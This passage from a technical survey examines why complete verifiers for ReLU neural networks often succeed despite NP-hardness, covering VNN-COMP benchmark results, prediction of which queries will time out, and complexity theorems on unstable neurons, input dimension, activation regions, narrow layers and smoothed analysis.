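Proposers can also set the radius close to the point where the answer changes. In one benchmark, networks predict how to operate a power grid, and the property is that the prediction violates the grid's physical constraints by no more than a given tolerance. The proposers adjusted the perturbation and the tolerance, and kept settings where a simple gradient attack could not easily find a counterexample. SuperSimple found no counterexamples in this benchmark and proved only 17 of the 69 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 62 and found six counterexamples that the simple attack had missed.

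α,β-CROWN therefore succeeded on 68 of 69 queries that a simple attack could not settle, and most of which simple bounds could not prove either. On the vision transformers, whose proposers had also filtered out easy queries, its success rate was 61.5%. Being in the hard range does not determine whether a query is solvable. The width of the range and the speed with which each split narrows it also matter, and both depend on the network.

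### Networks built without training

Training could produce networks that are easier to verify than those in the hardness proofs. The SAT ReLU benchmark can partly test this idea, because its networks encode Boolean formulas in almost the same way as the proofs do.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. Each has 2 to 100 variables and one to five times as many clauses. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs, so the largest possible network has 700 ReLUs. The first output reaches 1 when the input satisfies the formula. The second rises above 0 whenever an input is strictly between 0 and 1, which lets the property exclude such inputs. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the right answer to every query is known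 in advance.

Ladner and colleagues give the following results for 2026, with an average time limit of 100 seconds.

| Tool | Unsatisfiable formulas proved (of 50) | Satisfiable formulas solved (of 50) | Answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
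| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |

Four tools settled every query. Trying every assignment is infeasible for the larger formulas, since 100 variables allow about 10^30 assignments. These tools must therefore have eliminated most assignments in large groups. Finding a satisfying assignment was much easier than proving that none exists. Even SobolBox, which mainly samples inputs, solved 49 of the satisfiable formulas, but it proved none of the others unsatisfiable, and four more tools proved at most one. SuperSimple's 31 proofs deserve some caution because it also gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark, though it gave none on the rest of the main track.

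General-purpose optimisers may explain part of this success. All four perfect tools list Gurobi, a commercial solver for problems that combine linear constraints with yes-or-no choices. α,β-CROWN uses this kind of optimisation on smaller networks, and Bright can hand difficult cases to it. Gurobi cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA settled 99 queries without listing it.

No SAT solver took part in the competition, so the results don't show how much translating a formula into a network slows down solving. A modern SAT solver normally solves random formulas with 100 variables in far less than the 100 seconds allowed here. The benchmark therefore tests verifiers only on formulas that are easy for SAT solvers in their original form.

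The results still weaken the claim that constructed networks are hard to verify and trained ones easy. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 of the formula networks, but left 40 of 200 queries unresolved on trained CIFAR-100 networks with the same average time limit. The trained networks are far larger, so the comparison doesn't show that training makes verification harder. At the formula networks' sizes, encoding an NP-complete problem is not enough to make a query too hard for a good verifier.

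The two-level lattice networks in VNN-COMP are also untrained. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine generated them at random, and five tools gave the right answer on all 32. But these networks have only two inputs, and their properties compare the output with a randomly chosen number. That number will often be far from the network's true maximum or minimum, which leaves a large margin. The tools' success is therefore better evidence about small input spaces and easy properties than about random weights.

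None of these experiments compares a trained network with an otherwise identical one that has random weights. A randomly weighted classifier isn't trained to score one class clearly above the others, so its margins could be small, and this alone could make its queries difficult. Matching the queries by margin would remove this problem. Another useful comparison would be to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

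Sparsity, the share of weights that are zero, also lacks controlled comparisons. The lattice networks are sparse because Ferlez had to fit several separate computation paths into ordinary fully connected layers. The object-detection network in VNN-COMP was trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the network's 72 properties. But the competition has no dense version of either network. A controlled pruning experiment would remove weights from one network in steps, checking how its function and margins change and timing the same queries at each step.

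### Predicting which queries will time out

Researchers can also leave the networks unchanged and look for measurements that predict whether a solver will finish. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) did this in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, to their knowledge for the first time in neural network verification. They ran three verifiers on up to eleven benchmarks with a limit of 600 seconds per query. Every ten seconds, a statistical model estimated whether the query would finish in time.

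The researchers trained a separate model for each verifier and benchmark, and used only one network per benchmark, so differences in network size cannot explain the predictions. The SAT research recommends this kind of comparison between fast and slow queries from the same source.

Some of the model's inputs, or features, are available at the start:

- the prediction margin, which is the difference between the two highest class scores on the unperturbed image
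- the first bounds on the output, and the improved bounds if the verifier calculates them
- the smallest score difference that an attack could produce
- the number of unstable neurons

The prediction margin ignores the perturbations, so it differs from the query's margin. The query's true margin lies between the first lower bound and the smallest difference found by the attack. Branch and bound has to close the gap between these two values.

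Other features track the search as it runs, such as the number of cases, the share already proved, the current bounds and the depth of the tree of splits. The model is a random forest of 200 decision trees. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the queries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every query. They stopped a run only if the model predicted a timeout with at least 99% confidence.

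Among queries still running after ten seconds, the models correctly flagged an average of 84% of the timeouts and wrongly flagged 5% of the queries that would have finished. Stopping the flagged runs reduced the total running time to 36% of the original. The table shows some of the results for α,β-CROWN. The first two rows are for digit classifiers, named after their number of layers and neurons per layer, and the Marabou benchmark contains a CIFAR-10 network.

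| Benchmark | Queries | Solved, full runs | GPU hours, full runs | Solved, stopping early | GPU hours, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 960 | 868 | 31.4 | 868 | 22.0 |
| Digits, 8 × 100 | 947 | 767 | 41.3 | 766 | 17.9 |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 | 51.7 | 192 | 2.5 |
| Vision transformer | 500 | 251 | 41.9 | 251 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 24.7 | 360 | 4.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 421 | 14.6 | 421 | 4.5 |

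Most queries about these networks were either quick or far beyond the time limit, with few in between. Stopping hopeless runs early does not shorten the successful ones, so the 251 solved transformer queries took at most 1.9 hours in total, an average of no more than 28 seconds. The other 249 were still unsolved after 600 seconds. On the Marabou benchmark, the solved queries averaged at most 46 seconds. We would expect this pattern if the number of cases grows exponentially with some property of the query, and it suggests that a moderately longer limit would settle few more queries.

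The distribution was less extreme on the digit classifiers, where the solved queries may have averaged as much as 91 seconds and stopping early saved less time. All three verifiers solved a smaller share of queries on the deeper of the two digit networks. α,β-CROWN solved 90% on the five-layer network and 81% on the eight-layer one, but it solved 99% on a larger convolutional digit network from the same collection. The networks may differ in training and radius as well as in architecture, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of depth.

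The predictions failed in some cases. For the verifier VeriNet, the model wrongly flagged 53% of the solvable Marabou queries that ran past ten seconds. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to the model having few such queries to learn from. VeriNet still lost only eight queries, solving 168 instead of 176. On a small convolutional network, α,β-CROWN lost ten of its 979 solved queries.

A successful prediction also doesn't explain why a query is fast or slow. These predictions use all the features at once, so they don't separate the effect of the margin from that of the unstable neurons. Several features also describe the solver's progress. A query with only a few cases left after five minutes will probably finish, but that doesn't explain why the search went well. Kaulen and colleagues write that it is not known what makes some instances harder than others. A stronger test would train the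 model on some networks, using only the features available at the start, and check its predictions on others.

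## Theorems that test the proposed explanations

If a structure makes verification easy, we should be able to prove a limit on the running time when we assume it. We can then check whether that limit is low enough to explain why solvers finish the queries they do. If hard instances still exist under that assumption, the structure can't explain the solvers' success on its own.

Such limits usually depend on a number k that measures the structure, such as the number of unstable neurons. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a power of the instance's size, where f may grow quickly but the exponent doesn't depend on k. A running time of size^k is a weaker guarantee, although it is polynomial for every fixed k. For size 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k times the size is about a million, while size^k is 10^30.

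### Few unstable neurons

Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number k of unstable neurons, because a query can be answered by solving at most 2^k linear programs. Zhou and colleagues state this result for any piecewise-linear activation function with K pieces, where the maximum is K^k cases. For ReLUs, each neuron that tighter bounds make stable halves the maximum.

This guarantee is useful only for small k. Thirty unstable neurons allow about a billion cases, and 100 allow about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion linear programs a second, checking all the cases for 100 neurons would take 40 trillion years. The guarantee therefore can't explain success on queries with hundreds of unstable neurons. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because Sälzer and Lange's reduction gives a lower bound that is exponential in the number of ReLUs.

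An explanation has to account for the number of cases a verifier actually examines. On TinyImageNet, β-CROWN examines an average of 831 cases per verified image, fewer than the 1,024 (2^10) that ten unstable neurons would allow. A theorem might explain this with a small strong backdoor, a set of s neurons chosen so that the bounds prove the property in each of the 2^s cases.

But the verifier also has to find the set. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000, and the scores that verifiers use to pick a neuron are not guaranteed to find a good set.

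### Few inputs

A network with n neurons but few inputs has far fewer than 2^n activation patterns. If the network has one hidden layer and two inputs, each neuron switches between on and off along a line in the input plane. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so three neurons can't produce all eight patterns.

For m neurons and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d). Hanin and Rolnick (2019) start from this standard result in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. With 300 neurons and five inputs, the maximum is about 2 × 10^10, compared with about 2 × 10^90 possible on/off combinations.

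The aircraft networks have the same numbers of neurons and inputs, but their neurons are in six layers of 50. The boundary of a neuron in a later layer bends wherever an earlier neuron switches, so it can cut through many more regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer. The algorithm takes each region on which the earlier layers are linear and cuts it along the boundaries of the next layer's neurons. After the last layer, it solves a linear program in each piece. Fifty boundaries cut a five-dimensional region into at most 2.4 million pieces, so six layers give at most about 2 × 10^38 pieces.

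In general, the algorithm takes about n^(hd) steps for h hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs, times a polynomial in the instance size. This is polynomial if the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, but the exponent grows with both. Froese had asked whether verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, as it is in the number of unstable neurons. Froese and colleagues prove that it isn't, under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer.

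Their proof starts from the problem of finding a clique of k nodes in a graph, meaning k nodes that are all joined to each other. Trying every set of k nodes takes about n^k steps in a graph of n nodes, and most complexity theorists believe that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for the problem. The proof uses a version in which the nodes have k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour.

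The network has one input per colour. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that every pair of nodes has a different sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Three ReLUs produce a narrow spike of height 1 when an input equals the number of a node of that input's colour. Another three produce a spike when two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two nodes joined by an edge.

Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the blue nodes are 4 and 8, and an edge joins nodes 1 and 8. The inputs 1 and 8 produce one spike for the red node, one for the blue node, and one for the edge. The edge spike occurs because the inputs sum to 9, which no other pair does. With k colours, the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the clique, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that value.

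This reduction needs only k inputs however large the graph is, whereas earlier ones needed an input for each Boolean variable. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding cliques. Each additional hidden layer moves the problem up a level in a series of classes that theorists believe are increasingly hard. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs for any fixed depth, so no general algorithm can do much better than listing regions.

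Verification time for five-input networks is still polynomial for a fixed depth, so these theorems don't make such networks hard in the usual sense. But the guarantee is far too weak to explain the results on the aircraft networks. It allows up to 2 × 10^38 regions, while Zhou and colleagues' tests averaged about 12,600 cases on the easier instances.

Limited slopes and a positive margin give a more useful guarantee for networks with few inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most L when every input moves by at most 1, each input can move by up to R from its central value, and the margin is μ. A verifier can cut the input region into small boxes and run the network at the centre of each. It can discard a box if the output at the centre is far enough from failing that no point in the box can fail. About (LR/μ)^d boxes are enough for d inputs, regardless of the number of neurons.

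If LR/μ is 10, for instance, five inputs need about 100,000 boxes. The verifier doesn't need the margin in advance, because it can keep halving the boxes it can't yet discard. It does need a value for L, and Froese and colleagues prove that computing the smallest valid one is NP-hard. The verifier can instead use a larger value that is easier to compute, but it then needs more boxes.

This fits the low-dimensional successes better than a count of regions does. The six-input drone controller took 1.1 billion cases with complete clipping, about as many as dividing each input's range into 32 pieces would produce. The guarantee does not cover the clique networks, because their spikes are very narrow compared with the range of the inputs, or images, because they have too many inputs.

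### Few activation regions

The limit of 2 × 10^38 regions holds for any weights, and typical networks may have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in networks with random weights and constants, the average number of regions per unit of input volume is at most (T·N)^d/d!, where N is the number of neurons and d is the number of inputs. T depends on how steeply the neurons' values change and how tightly the random constants cluster. The formula does not include the number of layers.

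They also argue, less formally, that the average over the whole input space is about N^d/d!. For 300 neurons and five inputs, this is about 2 × 10^10, as for a single layer.

A network with one input shows why depth adds so few regions. A new region begins wherever a neuron switches on or off. A neuron switches many times only if its weighted input repeatedly rises and falls across zero. This requires either steep slopes or weights that fit together very precisely, and random weights rarely provide either. Each neuron therefore adds only a few switching points, whichever layer it is in.

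Hanin and Rolnick then trained small, fully connected networks and counted the regions along lines and planes through the input space. For three layers of 32 neurons, their formula predicts about 96 regions along a line and 4,608 on a plane. When they trained networks on handwritten digits, the number of regions on a plane fell slightly and then recovered. They also trained networks to memorise random labels, where more regions would help, but the number never changed by more than a small constant factor.

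Training therefore doesn't seem to produce the enormous numbers of regions that deep networks could have. But this evidence doesn't fully explain why verification works. The theorem assumes that T stays bounded, which training doesn't guarantee. It also applies only to cubes above a certain size, and the region in a robustness query may be smaller. The measurements cover one- and two-dimensional slices, while a digit image has 784 dimensions. If a network has no more neurons than inputs, the theorem's limit is simply 2^N.

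The number of regions is also only loosely related to how much work a verifier does, because one bound can rule out many regions at once. Hanin and Rolnick's result is most relevant to deep networks with few inputs, where it suggests that the steep, precisely coordinated functions in some hardness proofs are unusual.

### Narrow layers

Bournez and colleagues construct functions of this kind to find how narrow a network can be and still be hard to verify. Four neurons per layer are enough for NP-completeness, even with a single input between 0 and 1. With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time, because the output can only rise or only fall and has few bends. The cases of two and three neurons per layer remain open. If the input must be a valid encoding of an assignment, three neurons per layer are enough for NP-completeness, and only the case of two is open.

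Their encoding writes an assignment as digits in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The gaps between the permitted digits matter because the output of a ReLU network is continuous, so it needs an interval over which to change from one digit's value to the next.

Rejecting all the other numbers between 0 and 1 is harder. Bournez and colleagues use a function F that removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3, and otherwise returns 1. Since F(1) = 1, a rejected number stays at 1. For example, applying F to 7/16 gives 3/4, and applying it again gives 0. After n applications, the result is 0 only for the 2^n valid encodings. The network can reuse the same small block of neurons for each digit, so its width doesn't grow with the number of variables.

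F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the network has to replace each jump with a very steep slope. With n variables and m clauses, the proof uses a slope of 4^(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2). For three variables and eight clauses, that is 4^128, or about 10^77. The largest number in the common 32-bit format is about 3 × 10^38, so a network with these weights could not be stored in that format. A tighter proof might use smaller slopes, but we can infer little from this one about the networks people train.

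The theorem shows that narrow layers don't guarantee easy verification, except at width 1 and possibly 2 or 3. This exception has little practical use, since even the small aircraft networks have 50 neurons per layer.

### Generic weights

Networks with many inputs can be hard without steep slopes, but their hardness might still depend on exact weights that training would never produce. Smoothed analysis tests this by adding slight random noise to each number in an instance and averaging the running time over the noise. It then takes the highest such average over all instances. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced this method to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice even though some instances take it exponential time. A little noise makes those instances fast to solve on average.

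If the same were true of verification, it could explain why the solvers succeed. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so it would be unlikely to produce one of the rare hard instances.

Soltanalian's theorem of July 2026 rules out this explanation in its general form, assuming that NP is not contained in BPP, as most complexity theorists believe. BPP is the class of problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve with an error probability of at most one third. Under this assumption, no complete verifier has polynomial average running time on every network after normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) is added to weights between −1 and 1. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs.

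The proof needs a network whose margin grows with the network's size. In the clique network, the output misses its target by as little as 1 however large the graph is, so the combined noise on a large network could exceed that difference. Soltanalian instead starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

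Soltanalian uses four ReLUs for each clause. Three of them add 1/3 to the output for each true part of the clause, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true part after the first. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Rounding every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers the output, so inputs between 0 and 1 cannot raise the maximum. With m clauses, the largest output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable, and at most 3m/10 if every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

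The property requires the output to stay at or below 19m/60, which is between these values and m/60 from each. The noise can change the answer only if it moves the output by at least m/60 somewhere in the input region.

Soltanalian bounds the noise's total effect by multiplying the change in each weight by the most it could affect the output, then adding the results. The total is less than about 0.009m on average, and the margin is about 0.017m. As the network grows, the total becomes less likely to stray far from its average, and the probability that the answer changes is at most e^(−m/8).

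A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised test for satisfiability. The test would build the network, add noise and run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. It would report the formula as satisfiable if the verifier found a violation. It would err with probability well below one third.

The theorem also shows that a relative margin of 5% isn't enough to make verification easy in the worst case, because its margin of m/60 is 5% of the maximum m/3. Without noise, Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum is NP-hard for any multiplicative factor, so a larger percentage would not be enough either.

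A first bound close to the required value is not enough either. Before any noise is added, the triangle relaxation gives Soltanalian's network an upper bound of m/3 for every formula, because setting every input to 1/2 reaches that value in the relaxation. That bound is only about 5% above the threshold of 19m/60, but to close the gap the verifier must still show that no assignment satisfies more than 95% of the clauses, which is NP-hard in general.

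Soltanalian's paper is a single-author technical report. He acknowledges substantial use of language models to explore and check the proof, design experiments and draft the text. He compared the formula for the maximum with an independent optimiser on 18 small networks, and the results agreed up to rounding error. This agreement supports the construction but doesn't test the complexity theorem.

The theorem does not cover trained networks. Its noise changes only existing connections, so the formula can still be read from which inputs connect to which neurons. A fully connected network has no such pattern of missing connections. If the noise also created every missing connection, each neuron would receive noise from all the inputs, and the same calculation would work only if the noise shrank as the network grew. Training also adjusts all the weights together to fit the data, whereas the theorem's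 noise is independent across weights.

### A guarantee for trained networks

Soltanalian lists several assumptions under which verification could still be fast, including few unstable neurons, a fixed number of inputs and margins created by training. A theorem that explains the success on image networks would need to use a property that training tends to produce and that a verifier can measure with little computation. The property would also have to limit the number of cases to close to the number verifiers need in practice.

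For networks with one hidden layer, combining the margin with the errors of individual neurons gives a limit of this kind. Suppose the property sets an upper limit on the output. Until the verifier splits it, an unstable neuron with a positive output weight adds an error of at most that weight times the height of the neuron's triangle. Neurons with negative output weights add no error, because the two lower edges of the triangle follow the ReLU exactly. Once the remaining errors add up to less than the margin, the relaxation proves the property in every case.

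A network might have 1,000 unstable neurons, ten with an error of 1 each and 990 with an error of 0.001 each. If the margin is 1, splitting the ten with large errors is enough, because the remaining errors add up to 0.99. The verifier then needs at most 1,024 final cases instead of 2^1,000. It can find these ten by splitting the neurons with the largest errors first.

The same argument barely helps with Soltanalian's network. Each of the 3m neurons that represent parts of clauses has an error of 1/6, for a total of m/2, while the margin is m/60. Because the errors are equal, the verifier would have to split about 97% of these neurons before the argument applied.

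Experiments could show whether trained networks resemble the first example or the second. A researcher could rank the neurons in a query by their errors, estimate the margin with an attack and compare the predicted number of cases with the number the verifier needs. The calculation is less reliable in deep networks because later layers can enlarge or cancel an early neuron's error, so adding up the worst possible errors could give a total far above the true one.

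The property would have to depend on the weights as well as the function they compute, because ReluSplitter can increase the errors without changing the function. Certified training penalises such errors, but ordinary training optimises only for accurate predictions, so a theorem about ordinary training would have to prove that it produces small or concentrated errors as a side effect.
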